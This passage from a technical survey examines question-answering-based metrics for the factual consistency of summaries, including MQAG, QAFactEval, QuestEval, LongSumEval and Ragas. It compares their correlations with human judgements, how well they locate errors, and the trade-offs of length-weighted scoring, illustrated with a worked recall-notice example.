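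However, the model that writes the wrong options is given only the summary, so it would include 12,000 only by chance. Without that option, the reader with the notice would have no correct answer to choose and might give each option a probability of 0.25, reducing the distance to 0.69. An invented fine would lead to the same result, because the notice supports none of the options. MQAG would still detect both errors, but less clearly. If the reader guessed 20,000, MQAG would miss the error completely.

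MQAG also filters out bad questions. If the reader is unsure of the answer even when given the summary the question came from, the question is probably faulty. Manakul and colleagues measure this uncertainty by the effective number of options, which is 1 when the reader is certain and 4 when it spreads its probability evenly across the four options. They drop questions that score above 2, which leaves 30 to 36 of every 50.

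On the summaries that Wang and colleagues collected, scores from summary questions correlated much more strongly with human judgements than scores from source questions. Before filtering, the correlations were 0.51 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.40 on XSum for summary questions, compared with 0.27 and 0.02 for source questions. This is to be expected, because the raters judged consistency, which is what summary questions test.

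Comparing probabilities seems to help most when summaries are heavily reworded. In the more reworded half of the XSum summaries, the best version of MQAG had a correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.18 for QAGS, 0.16 for FEQA and 0.06 for QuestEval.

### Which component matters most?

These metrics differ in so many ways that their scores don't show which choices matter. In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) split the procedure into components and changed one at a time. They measured balanced accuracy on the six datasets that Laban and colleagues collected, where each summary is labelled consistent or inconsistent. The best combination, which they named QAFactEval, scored 77.5 on the validation data. The table gives the score when one component is replaced with its weakest alternative.

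| Component | Best choice | Weakest alternative | Score with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases to ask about | noun phrases | named entities | 66.4 |
| Question writer | BART, trained on QA2D | T5, trained on SQuAD | 67.0 |
| Treatment of unanswerable questions | filter and penalty | neither | 67.4 |
| Comparison of answers | learned scorer | exact match | 68.4 |
| Reader model | Electra-large | UnifiedQA-base | 75.7 |

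The choice of phrases mattered most because it determines which claims the check tests. Selecting named entities yielded only three answers per summary on average, while each of the other methods yielded more than ten. A program that picked only people, organisations and places would generate no question about the number of bottles in Summary B, although many entity-finding programs also pick numbers and dates.

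The best question-writing model was less fluent than some others. Its questions were about 17 words or word pieces long, compared with about 10 for the other models, and copied most of their wording from the summary. For example, one summary reported that the football pundit Paul Merson was unhappy with Andros Townsend's call-up to the England squad. The best model produced the clumsy question "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?", and the question-answering model found the right answer. When a more fluent model produced "What is Paul Merson not happy with?", the question-answering model returned "he shouldn't have been in the squad", which received a score of only 0.30.

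A summary can still lose two points for one error when the questions are long, in this example through a question like "What is the reason for the recall of 20,000 bottles?" This does little harm on a benchmark that only tests whether a summary contains any error, but it would distort a score meant to show what share of the facts are correct.

Exact match scored 68.4 and F1 scored 71.7 when used to compare answers. LERC, a model trained on 40,000 human judgements of how well two answers agree, performed best. This supports the earlier evidence against counting shared words.

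The last two rules concern unanswerable questions. The filter drops questions that the reader can't answer from the summary, and without it the score was 73.8. The penalty gives zero to any question that the reader can't answer from the source. Without it, the reader has to give its most probable answer anyway, and the score was 72.1. The false date of death in the FEQA example shows why the penalty helps. If the article gives no date of death, a reader that has to name one may well choose 5 March 1898, the only full date in the passage, which would match the summary. The penalty can also give zero to a question about a correct claim. In an example from Fabbri and colleagues, a summary stated that "the band" will perform two shows. The reader marked the question about it as unanswerable, although the article named Twisted Sister.

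### Why the reader model mattered least

All five reader models scored between 75.7 and 77.5. Fabbri and colleagues conclude that the ability to answer questions does not limit the metric. This is surprising, because the manual checks of QAGS and FEQA found that the reader model made most of the mistakes.

The design of the experiment explains part of the difference. For every reader tested, Electra-large decided whether a question had an answer in the source, so the replacement readers could only change the answers to questions it had already accepted. The drop to 72.1 without the penalty suggests that deciding whether an answer exists is the harder and more important task. The long questions repeat much of the wording around the answer, which probably also helped the weaker readers.

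Wang and colleagues found something similar. They tried three question-answering models whose scores on SQuAD 2.0 ranged from 76 to 84, and the best model gave the lowest correlation on CNN/DailyMail, 51.4 compared with 55.2 for the weakest. A somewhat better model may not help much if all the models fail on the same difficult questions. Neither experiment shows that a poor model would be good enough, because all the models tested were strong for their time.

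### Benchmark results

On the test data, QAFactEval had a balanced accuracy of 77.8. The older QuestEval scored 68.2, and the best entailment metric without extra training on summaries scored 75.7. QAFactEval scored higher than this entailment metric on five of the six datasets, but lower on FactCC (84.1 versus 89.8).

Fabbri and colleagues also trained a small model to combine QAFactEval with an entailment metric. The combination scored 78.3 after training on artificial errors and 79.5 after training on human labels from each dataset. Training either metric alone on the human labels brought no improvement, so the gain seems to come from the two methods catching different errors. The score of 79.5 was significantly better than the best earlier result. They report no significance test for QAFactEval's 2.1-point lead over the entailment metric, so question checks had at most a modest advantage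 in 2021.

Several groups have tested their metrics on the 474 summaries that Wang and colleagues collected. The table gives each metric's Pearson correlation with the human judgements.

| Metric | Reported by | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | Wang and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| QAGS | Manakul and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| FEQA | Manakul and colleagues | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| MQAG | Manakul and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.41 |
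| QuestEval | Scialom and colleagues | not reported | 0.29 |
| QuestEval | Fabbri and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| QuestEval | Manakul and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| QAFactEval | Fabbri and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.44 |

QAFactEval has the highest correlation on both datasets. But two papers that used the same CNN/DailyMail summaries report figures for QuestEval that differ by a factor of two, possibly because of differences in software or settings. A lead of a few hundredths between metrics from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one metric is better.

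### QuestEval: both directions in one score

QuestEval asks summary questions and source questions, and combines the results:

precision = the average F1 between the answers from the source and from the summary, over all summary questions

recall = the sum of weight × probability that the summary answers the question, divided by the sum of the weights, over all source questions

QuestEval = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

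The last line is the harmonic mean, which is low whenever either part is low. Recall tests whether the summary contains an answer, not whether the answer is right. Scialom and colleagues chose this because F1 gives zero to a correct answer that is worded differently, such as "ACL" for "Association for Computational Linguistics". They acknowledge that a summary can then get credit for a wrong answer. *QFS-Composer* (2026), a paper on summarisation for languages with few resources, describes the recall part as a comparison of answers, but the published formula doesn't include one.

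The weights come from a model trained to predict which questions are important. It was trained on news articles with human-written summaries, and a question counted as important if the human summary answered it. The weights slightly raised the correlation with ratings of relevance, from 0.375 to 0.392. Scialom and colleagues point out that importance depends on the reader, since a buyer and a seller may look for different things in the same contract. A model trained on news summaries might well give little weight to a question about a batch number.

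For the recall notice, with equal weights, a perfect reader model and numbers without the word "bottles", the scores are:

| | Precision | Recall | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Summary B | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Summary C | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Summary A contains no errors but scores lowest, well below Summary B, which gives the wrong number of bottles. This illustrates Fabbri and colleagues' objection that using source questions may conflate consistency with relevance. Someone using QuestEval to find summaries with errors would reject Summary A instead of Summary B.

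Scialom and colleagues' own results support the objection. On SummEval, the combined score correlated at 0.42 with consistency ratings, compared with 0.47 for summary questions alone. On the XSum summaries from QAGS, the figures were 0.29 and 0.33. The combined score did better as an overall grade. Its average correlation across SummEval's four ratings, which also include coherence and fluency, was 0.335, compared with 0.284 for summary questions alone (precision) and 0.275 for source questions alone (recall). It seems better to report the two parts separately, since an average can't show whether a summary is wrong or merely incomplete.

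### What language models changed

General-purpose language models have mostly superseded these metrics, but the first attempts to use these models did not improve results. When Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write the questions for MQAG, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.39 on CNN/DailyMail and from 0.40 to 0.13 on XSum. GPT-3 also wrote all 50 requested questions for only about a quarter of the texts.

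A version from 2025, in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, has GPT-3.5-Turbo write yes/no questions about the summary and answer them from both texts with "yes", "no" or "unknown". The pairs of answers show what kind of error has occurred. For a Summary B that also mentioned a fine, the results might be:

| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
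| Did Tilbrook recall 20,000 bottles? | yes | no | altered fact |
| Did Tilbrook receive a fine? | yes | unknown | invented fact |
| Has anyone reported an injury? | no | no | consistent |
| Did Tilbrook recall more than 10,000 bottles? | yes | yes | consistent, but the error goes unnoticed |

As the last row shows, a yes/no question reveals the error only if it contains one of the two numbers or a limit between them.

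The scoring rule also counts a pair of "unknown" answers as consistent. If the model added a yes/no version of "Which shops sold the syrup?", neither text would contain the answer, and the score for the original Summary B would rise from 7/8 to 8/9. QAGS would have dropped this question because the summary doesn't contain the answer.

The most useful addition is a self-check, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo writes an answer key along with the questions and later answers the questions from the summary. The score is the share of its answers that match the key. A perfect evaluator would score 1, because the key and the answers come from the same short text. In a test on 6,370 BBC articles with seven summarisation methods, the average score was between 0.83 and 0.87. Formatting errors also count as failures and may explain part of the shortfall.

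One of the seven methods, TextRank, copies two sentences from the article, so its summaries should have a consistency of 1, but they scored 0.80. All seven methods scored between 0.79 and 0.83, which is too close for an evaluator that makes this many mistakes to rank them. The BBC's own summaries scored clearly lower, at 0.62, since journalists often put facts there that the article doesn't repeat. Extracting statements from the summary and checking each against the article did better on the self-check, scoring from 0.87 to 0.93. GPT-3.5-Turbo is several generations old. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, and the self-check is an inexpensive way to test this.

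The 2026 version by Nguyen and colleagues returns each mismatch as a question with the answers from the source and the summary, which a model can use to correct the summary. It includes "why" and "how" questions, which are useful because summaries by language models often contain subtle distortions, such as shifted quantities, reversed causes and events in the wrong order, as Liu and colleagues note. A question about a noun phrase can catch a wrong number but may miss a reversed cause, since the noun phrases may all stay the same.

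*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises question-based metrics for their computing time and their dependence on both a question writer and a reader. The dependence remains when one language model does both tasks. The choice of questions may also have become less reliable, because QAGS and QAFactEval used a program to find the phrases in the summary and then wrote questions about them, while a prompted model chooses what to ask. Nguyen and colleagues request 4 to 10 questions per summary. If a model asked about four of the eight facts in Summary B at random, it would miss the number of bottles half the time. Listing all the facts first and then writing one question for each would avoid this problem, but would require another model call.

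## Do the scores agree with human readers and point to the right errors?

A good check gives low scores to the summaries that people judge bad, and its failed questions show where the errors are. Researchers have tested both properties against human annotation. Agreement on scores ranges from strong to almost none, partly because some tests rank whole systems and others rank single summaries. Question-based metrics have done poorly at locating errors.

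### Agreement on scores

The broadest recent test is by Nguyen and colleagues, who compared their metric, LongSumEval, with human ratings on seven datasets. Its coverage score is the share of source questions that the summary can answer. Its consistency score uses summary questions and a cut-off:

consistency = sum of all answer similarities above 0.6 ÷ number of summary questions

They tried three measures of similarity between answers: exact or partial match, word overlap (F1), and the cosine between embeddings. With word overlap, the cut-off removes the half credit for the wrong answer "20,000 bottles". But a correct answer can also get zero, because "twice the dose" and "double dose" have an F1 of 0.4 when "the" counts as a word. Summary B would then score 6/8 instead of 7/8.

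Two openly available language models, Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Linkbricks-V6-32B, wrote and answered the questions. Kendall's correlation measured how well the metric agreed with the human ratings. Without ties, it is the number of pairs that the two put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The table gives the correlations for consistency, with ranges where the three similarity measures gave different results.

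| Dataset | Documents | Items ranked | Llama-3.1-8B | Linkbricks-V6-32B | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | news | 16 systems | 0.37 to 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.68 | 0.57 |
| QAGS-CNN/DM | news | 235 summaries | 0.18 to 0.30 | 0.18 to 0.31 | 0.17 |
| QAGS-XSUM | news | 239 summaries | 0.07 to 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.20 | 0.18 |
| arXiv | scientific papers | 12 systems | 0.30 to 0.33 | 0.18 to 0.48 | 0.27 |
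| GovReport | government reports | 12 systems | −0.33 to −0.06 | 0.03 to 0.27 | −0.18 |
| TLDR | Reddit posts | single summaries | 0.14 to 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.25 | 0.25 |
| PatentSumEval | patents | 5 systems | 0.00 to 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Nguyen and colleagues don't state which items they ranked, but it can be inferred from their results. SummEval's 16 systems form 120 pairs, so without ties every correlation must be a multiple of 1/60, and all the SummEval figures in their main table are. The best one, 0.683, means 101 pairs were in the right order and 19 in the wrong order. Similarly, the arXiv and GovReport figures fit 12 systems, and the patent figures fit five, although that dataset has summaries from six. The two QAGS datasets contain only one system each, so the correlations there must be calculated across summaries. On TLDR, even a correlation of 0.046 was highly significant, which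 is only possible with a very large number of items.

This makes the 0.80 on the patents much weaker evidence than it appears. Five systems form ten pairs, and the metric ordered nine of them correctly. A random ordering has a 5 in 120 chance of doing at least this well, and Nguyen and colleagues do not mark the result as statistically significant. Much simpler measures produce equally strong correlations on this dataset. A companion paper, *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reports 0.80 for ROUGE-1, which counts overlapping words, and −0.80 for a readability formula. Taken at face value, the second figure would mean that patent summaries are more accurate when they are harder to read.

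The GovReport results have a similar problem because they cover only 12 systems. A correlation of 0.03 means that the metric put 34 pairs of systems in the right order and 32 in the wrong order. With 12 systems, a correlation needs to reach about 0.45 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The older metrics' negative results on these reports, such as QuestEval's −0.18 for consistency and −0.36 for coverage, therefore do not prove that they rank systems backwards, but they do show that nobody should rely on these metrics for long reports. QAEval scored exactly 0.000 in many of the tests, probably because it gave every system the same score.

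The reports may also be shorter than the average of 27,631 words that Nguyen and colleagues give. The same table lists the average QAGS-XSUM summary, which is a single sentence, as 105 words. The unit is probably characters, which would make the average report about 4,500 words long.

The three datasets with correlations over summaries are the most relevant to someone checking a single summary. The best correlation on QAGS-XSUM, 0.20, corresponds to ordering roughly 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. QuestEval, from 2021, reached 0.18. LongSumEval had a clear lead only on QAGS-CNN/DM.

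### Asking the same model for a rating

In the companion paper, Nguyen and colleagues also had Linkbricks-V6-32B read the source and the summary and rate the summary from 1 to 5, without using any questions. QuestEval's correlations are the same in both papers, so the two sets of results appear comparable. For the question-based consistency scores, the table uses the best of the three similarity measures.

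| Dataset | Consistency: questions | Consistency: rating | Coverage: questions | Coverage: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| QAGS-CNN/DM | 0.31 | 0.63 | – | – |
| QAGS-XSUM | 0.20 | 0.61 | – | – |
| arXiv | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| GovReport | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.52 | −0.14 |
| TLDR | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| PatentSumEval | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.95 |

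The plain rating agreed with people better than question answering did on all three datasets with correlations for individual summaries. Ratings from 1 to 5 produce many ties, which can raise Kendall's correlation when the human labels are also coarse, but this can hardly explain the difference between 0.20 and 0.61. Writing and answering questions apparently lost information that the model could use when it compared the two texts directly.

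The exception is coverage of long documents, where the questions did much better than the rating, perhaps because they force the model to look for particular facts. With only 12 systems this is weak evidence, though the GovReport result of 0.52 is statistically significant. On arXiv, the correlation for coverage was 0.67 with 3 to 6 questions, 0.39 with 9 to 15 and 0.58 with 12 to 18. Chance seems a simpler explanation for this pattern than Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion that long documents may need either a few well-chosen questions or many.

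Three people also inspected the questions and answers. They found that 92% of the questions asked for key information and that 98% of them could be answered from the document, but only 60% of the question sets covered everything a summary should mention. About a quarter of the model's answers were "no answer", and one in eight of these was wrong because the information was there. Each such mistake counts as an omission in a coverage score.

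### Failed questions as feedback

An editor can see what to change from a failed question, but not from a rating of 3 out of 5. For Summary C, LongSumEval would return the question "Which batch is faulty?", and a language model would then revise the summary to answer it.

Among patent summaries with coverage below 0.60, revision raised average coverage from 0.43 to 0.79 (84%). On arXiv papers, revision raised average coverage by 10% but lowered consistency from 0.78 to 0.73 (5.9%). Adding facts to a summary creates more chances for error. When Nguyen and colleagues selected only the arXiv summaries with low consistency, their consistency rose by 28%.

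However, the same metric, using the same language model, both supplied the feedback and measured these gains. Nguyen and colleagues set the model to give nearly deterministic output, so it would presumably write the same questions about a patent each time. The metric would then test the revised summary on the questions that the reviser had been told to address, and the score could rise even if the summary covered the rest of the patent no better. The results table also doesn't give the lengths of the revised summaries, and longer summaries usually cover more.

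Selecting the worst summaries exaggerates the gains further. If a score is noisy, some summaries score badly by chance, and their average will rise when they are scored again even if nothing has improved. On Daily Mail articles, consistency rose by 35% among the summaries with low scores but by only 0.1% among all summaries.

Human judgements would be better evidence. In the companion paper, Nguyen and colleagues used ratings and short explanations, instead of questions, as feedback and had people compare the original and revised summaries. The evaluators preferred the revised version for coverage in 97% of cases, for accuracy in 62% and for clarity in 46%. This suggests that feedback from a model can repair omissions, but it doesn't show that questions are better feedback than explanations.

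### Finding the wrong words

If the summary and the source give different answers to a question, it seems natural to conclude that the summary's answer is the error. Wang and colleagues presented this as an advantage of QAGS, because the questions and answers would show which words are inconsistent and why. Others later used question-based metrics to correct summaries automatically.

Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, were the first to test systematically whether question-based metrics point to the right errors. They used two datasets of news summaries, CLIFF and GD21, in which people had marked the wrong words. They tested how QuestEval (using only the questions it generates from the summary) and QAFactEval judged each name and noun phrase, counting a phrase as wrong if it contained any marked word.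 They left out the marked words outside these phrases, which were mostly verbs and prepositions and made up about a quarter of the total. This omission favoured the metrics.

For comparison, they used two methods that don't use questions. Exact match flags any noun, number, adjective or pronoun that doesn't occur in the source. It would catch "20,000" in Summary B, but it would miss the error if a summary gave 30 April as the recall date, because the notice mentions that date as the refund deadline. The other method, dependency-arc entailment (DAE), uses a trained model to check each grammatical link between two words.

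The table gives F1 scores for finding wrong phrases. A method scores high only if it flags most of the wrong phrases and few correct ones. The table includes only phrases that both question-based metrics judged.

| Method | GD21 (XSum) | CLIFF (CNN/DailyMail) | CLIFF (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Exact match | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
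| DAE | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

Exact match, which involves no understanding of the text, did better than both question-based metrics on every dataset. The differences were statistically significant except against QAFactEval on GD21, a test set of 46 summaries. On GD21, however, the question-based metrics were better than both other methods at detecting whether a summary contained any error.

### How a question inherits an error

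The main cause is that a question about one phrase usually repeats other words from the same sentence. In an example from Kamoi and colleagues, a summary correctly mentions a collection of matchbox labels but invents the detail that the collecting has lasted 15 years. To check "matchbox labels", the program generates the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The article mentions nothing collected for 15 years, so an accurate reader model finds no answer, and the metric flags "matchbox labels" as wrong.

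The same could happen with Summary B. Its first sentence contains five facts, and only the number of bottles is wrong. A program that writes long questions might generate "When did Tilbrook recall 20,000 bottles of its children's cough syrup?" The notice mentions no recall of 20,000 bottles, so the reader model returns "unanswerable", and the metric flags the correct date, 3 March, as an error. If the questions about the maker, the product and the reason also include 20,000 bottles, the metric flags all five facts. Four of the five flags are false alarms, and the consistency score is 3/8 instead of 7/8.

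Questions often repeat errors from the summary they are meant to check. In the incorrect XSum summaries from CLIFF, 93% of QAFactEval's questions repeated an invented detail, compared with 45% of QuestEval's shorter questions. These inherited errors usually made the verdicts worse. On the CNN/DailyMail summaries, QAFactEval marked 93% of correct phrases as correct when the question contained no inherited error, but only 65% when it contained an invented detail. Inherited errors aren't the only problem, since on GD21 it marked just 29% of correct phrases as correct even without them.

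Shorter questions inherit fewer errors from the summary but can be too vague. One summary correctly reported heavy rain in Cambridgeshire. The question "Where was there heavy rain?" has one answer in the summary, but the article names several places, so a reader model could reasonably answer "Norfolk and Lincolnshire". The metric would then wrongly flag Cambridgeshire as an error. The right question length depends on which parts of the summary sentence are wrong, which the metric is supposed to detect.

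To see whether better questions would help, Kamoi and colleagues wrote 2,186 questions themselves for 150 summaries. For each phrase, they wrote the shortest possible question, the longest reasonable one and, where they could, some in between. They replaced QAFactEval's own questions with these. Questions of all three lengths were no better at locating errors than the automatic ones.

Results improved only when they picked the best question for each phrase after looking at the human labels. They conclude that a suitable question exists for most phrases but that there is no way to select it in advance. They may be overestimating how often a suitable question exists, because choosing among several scores after seeing the correct answer improves results even if the scores differ only by chance.

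### In defence of question-based metrics

Inherited errors occur only in summaries that already contain an error, so, as Kamoi and colleagues acknowledge, they don't make the verdict on the whole summary wrong. They are tolerable if the goal is only to reject faulty summaries, but not if a program will correct the summaries automatically, because it might replace a correct date and leave the wrong number in place.

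The reader models of 2022 were also limited to returning a phrase or no answer. A current language model could reply that the recall was on 3 March but covered 12,000 bottles, which would show that the summary has the date right and the number wrong. This might solve much of the problem, but only if the metric's instructions allow such replies. LongSumEval instructs the model to give a concise answer or "UNANSWERABLE".

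Methods that don't use questions can also detect errors without locating them. *MedHal-Loc* (2026) tested detectors of false statements in medical answers. One detector splits an answer into triples of subject, relation and object so that people can see which part is wrong. It was second best at detecting errors but located them no better than chance. Its triples left out some of the text, and none covered the wrong word "Norway", for example. The methods that located errors well checked clauses, sentences or other passages that together covered at least 99.7% of the text. QAFactEval also leaves some text unchecked, because its filter for bad questions removes about 30% of the phrases.

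### Smaller questions

Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, tried to prevent inherited errors by making the questions as small as possible. Their method, QASemConsistency, splits each sentence into question-answer pairs that connect one action with one participant or circumstance. Words such as "someone" and "something" replace everything else. For the first sentence of Summary B, the pairs would include:

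- Who recalled something? Tilbrook.
- When did someone recall something? On 3 March.
- What did someone recall? 20,000 bottles of its children's cough syrup.

A person or a model then judges whether the source supports each pair. No reader model has to find an answer, so vague questions do less harm. Only the last pair is wrong, and the date is not marked as an error. But this pair still combines the number with the product. Cattan and colleagues describe the same limitation, using the example of a car that is described as blue but should be red. The method also misses errors in the links between statements. In another of their examples, a man misses his train and is therefore late. A summary saying that he missed the train because he was late would produce equivalent pairs.

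Crowd workers judged 3,098 pairs from summaries, biographies and search engines' answers. For 27% of the actions, the source supported some pairs and not others, so a single verdict on the whole statement would have been too coarse. Agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72 for the summaries (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). It was only 0.35 when people marked wrong words for CLIFF. Some of the difference may come from training, since Cattan and colleagues gave their workers detailed instructions and personal feedback.

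People also compared 37 pairs of summaries for consistency. Their preferences had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with the share of supported question-answer pairs when people judged whether each answer was supported, and 0.54 when GPT-4o did. The GPT-4o result is the fairer comparison with an older automatic question-based metric, which reached 0.20. On 16 pairs of biographies, the older metric did slightly better (0.81 compared with 0.71), but this sample is too small to show which metric is better.

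GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on single pairs was 76% for summaries and 82% for biographies. Cattan and colleagues didn't repeat Kamoi and colleagues' test, so it is unclear how much better an automatic version is than QAFactEval at locating errors.

The method is close to an entailment check, but the questions seem to help. When Cattan and colleagues turned the question-answer pairs into ordinary statements, the balanced accuracy of another model, Gemma 2 9B, fell by 3 to 6 points. They think the question makes clear which part of the statement to check. But a small language model did the rewriting, and its mistakes may account for some of the drop.

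### How far do people agree with each other?

All these tests use human annotations as the correct answer, but people often disagree about errors in summaries, especially about where they are. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people marked errors in the same texts. In the longer texts, one group marked 176 errors and the other 154, and the F1 score between them was 0.20 under a strict definition of a match and 0.34 under a looser one. Every language model tested agreed with people less than the two groups agreed with each other.

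Low F1 scores for locating errors are therefore partly due to noisy labels. But noisy labels don't explain why the question-based metrics did worse than exact match and DAE in Kamoi and colleagues' test, because all of them were scored against the same labels.

Experts aren't a perfect standard either. In *STORYSUMM* (2024), a study of story summaries, experts found 19 unfaithful summaries that the ordinary annotators had passed, but missed 11 that the annotators had caught. Cattan and colleagues rechecked ten CLIFF summaries that the original annotators had marked as fully supported but in which their own workers had found unsupported pairs. Seven contained errors, two were debatable, and the new workers were wrong about one.

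Some disagreements come from unclear rules. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,044 summary sentences, with a separate category for those that a reader can verify only with outside knowledge. For example, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Annotators will accept this if they know that Masters winners receive a green jacket, but others may judge it unsupported. About 9% of the sentences required outside knowledge, and fewer than 1% had ambiguous wording. In GPT-5's summaries, 16% of sentences fell into one of these two categories, and about 6% were clearly unfaithful. When errors are this rare, the rule for outside knowledge can affect a score more than the errors do.

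Human labels may also be too lenient in a way that favours question-based scores. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* tested whether annotators apply this rule when they give one label to a whole summary. Five language models judged every sentence in four collections of summaries. The human labels usually correlated better with the average of a summary's sentence verdicts than with its worst verdict. This was true for all five models on two of the collections and for three of the five on the other two. Annotators seem to accept a summary if most of it is right.

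A manual review of summaries labeled "faithful" in which all five models had flagged the same sentence supported this. Depending on the collection, 50% to 89% of the flagged sentences contained real errors. The samples were small, with at most 28 sentences per collection.

By this standard, many annotators would pass Summary B, since seven of its eight facts are correct. A question-based score of 0.88 would agree with them, while a strict check that rejected the summary for giving the wrong number of bottles would appear to be mistaken. A metric can therefore rank higher on such labels by being as lenient as the annotators. The QAGS labels are less vulnerable to this because the crowd workers judged each sentence separately.

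## How can accuracy and length be combined in one score?

Even an error-free question-answering check would give its highest score to a word-for-word copy of the source, and a score based only on brevity would be highest for an empty page. Combining the two into one score requires deciding how many extra words to accept for one more fact, and the formulas in use imply very different answers.

Accuracy here is the plain score from source questions: 0.40 for Summary A, 0.70 for Summary B and 0.90 for Summary C.

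### The Ragas score

The summarization score in Ragas has an optional length term, called the conciseness score:

QA score = correctly answered questions ÷ all questions

conciseness score = 1 − min(summary length, source length) ÷ source length

summarization score = QA score × (1 − coeff) + conciseness score × coeff

The conciseness score is one minus the length fraction. The fraction is capped at one so that the score can't fall below zero when a summary is longer than its source. The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.

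The coeff parameter is the weight of conciseness, though it is easy to mistake for the weight of accuracy. Its default is 0.5, so accuracy and conciseness count equally. To give accuracy a weight of 0.8, a user must set coeff to 0.2. Setting it to 0.8 by mistake would put Summary A first with 0.80 and Summary C last with 0.58.

The manual doesn't specify the unit of length, but its worked example suggests characters. The source has 48 words or 310 characters, the summary has 27 words or 183 characters, and the printed score is 0.6423387. If seven of eight answers are right, measuring length in characters gives (0.875 + 0.4097) ÷ 2, which matches the printed score, while measuring it in words gives 0.656.

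At the default weight, an empty summary scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for conciseness, so its total is 0.5. A full copy scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for conciseness, so its total is also 0.5. In an older version of the manual, the developers of Ragas wrote that they wanted neither copies nor empty summaries, and the formula does keep both from scoring high. But both are useless as summaries, and a score of 0.5 makes them look mediocre.

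The equal-weight formula can be rewritten to show what 0.5 means:

score = 0.5 + (accuracy − length fraction) ÷ 2

If the facts are spread evenly, a random quarter of the notice contains about a quarter of them, so it also scores about 0.5. The score therefore measures how much better a summary is than random deletion. With other weights, a full copy and a random quarter get different scores. When accuracy has a weight of 0.8, a full copy scores 0.80, well above Summary B and just below Summary C.

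### Five rules and three winners

The table shows five rules applied to the recall notice, with lengths measured in words. The conciseness scores are 0.90 for Summary A, 0.75 for Summary B and 0.50 for Summary C.

| Rule | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights: 0.5 × accuracy + 0.5 × conciseness | 0.65 | 0.725 | 0.70 | B |
| Accuracy first: 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × conciseness | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.82 | C |
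| Product: accuracy × conciseness | 0.36 | 0.525 | 0.45 | B |
| Density: correct facts per ten words | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | A |
| Minimum: the lower of consistency and coverage | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | C |

Each of the three summaries ranks first under at least one of the five rules. This is possible because each longer summary is also more accurate, so the order depends entirely on how heavily a rule penalizes length. A fourth summary with 60 words and six correct facts would be longer and less accurate than Summary B, so it would rank below Summary B under all five rules.

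The product improves on the weighted average by giving zero to both an empty summary and a full copy. Density has the opposite problem from accuracy, since it favours extremely short summaries. "Tilbrook recalled cough syrup" has two facts in four words, or 5.0 facts per ten words, and would score much higher than Summary A.

Mastra and DeepEval use the minimum rule, so a summary can't pass if it is accurate but nearly empty, or thorough but wrong. The rule has no length term, so a full copy of the source scores 1, and Mastra's manual advises users to add a length check.

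Summary B comes first under two rules even though it gives the wrong number of bottles. The four rules with a length term score a wrong answer the same as a missing one. The minimum rule includes consistency, but Summary B's consistency (0.88) is higher than its coverage (0.70), so it doesn't affect the result. Deleting "20,000" would raise the equal-weight score only from 0.725 to 0.7275 and leave the minimum at 0.70. For a recall notice, a wrong number seems clearly worse than no number. Checking consistency first and rejecting any summary with an error would be safer. Summary C would then beat Summary A under every rule except density.

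The equal-weight result is also fragile. Summary C overtakes Summary B when accuracy's weight exceeds 0.56, and Summary A comes first when that weight is below 0.33. At equal weights, Summary B leads by only 0.025 and each of the ten questions is worth 0.05, so one mistake by the reader model could reverse the order.

### How much accuracy must a longer summary gain?

Under a weighted average, a longer summary breaks even when its gain in accuracy makes up for its loss in conciseness. If w is the weight of accuracy:

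gain in accuracy needed = (1 − w) ÷ w × increase in length fraction

When accuracy and length have equal weights, a longer summary must gain as much in accuracy as it adds in length fraction to match a shorter one's score. Summary C's length fraction is 0.25 higher than Summary B's, so C needs an accuracy of 0.95 to match B, but it has only 0.90. If accuracy has a weight of 0.8, C needs only a quarter of that gain in accuracy.

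Under the product rule, a longer summary can match a shorter one only if its accuracy equals the shorter summary's score (accuracy times conciseness) divided by the longer summary's conciseness. To match Summary B, Summary C would need an accuracy of 0.70 × 0.75 ÷ 0.50, or 1.05. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so no 100-word summary of this notice could beat Summary B, even with all ten facts.

| Rule | Accuracy B needs to match A (it has 0.70) | Accuracy C needs to match B (it has 0.90) |
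|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy first | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Product | 0.48 | 1.05 (impossible) |
| Density | 1.00 | 1.40 (impossible) |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.70 |
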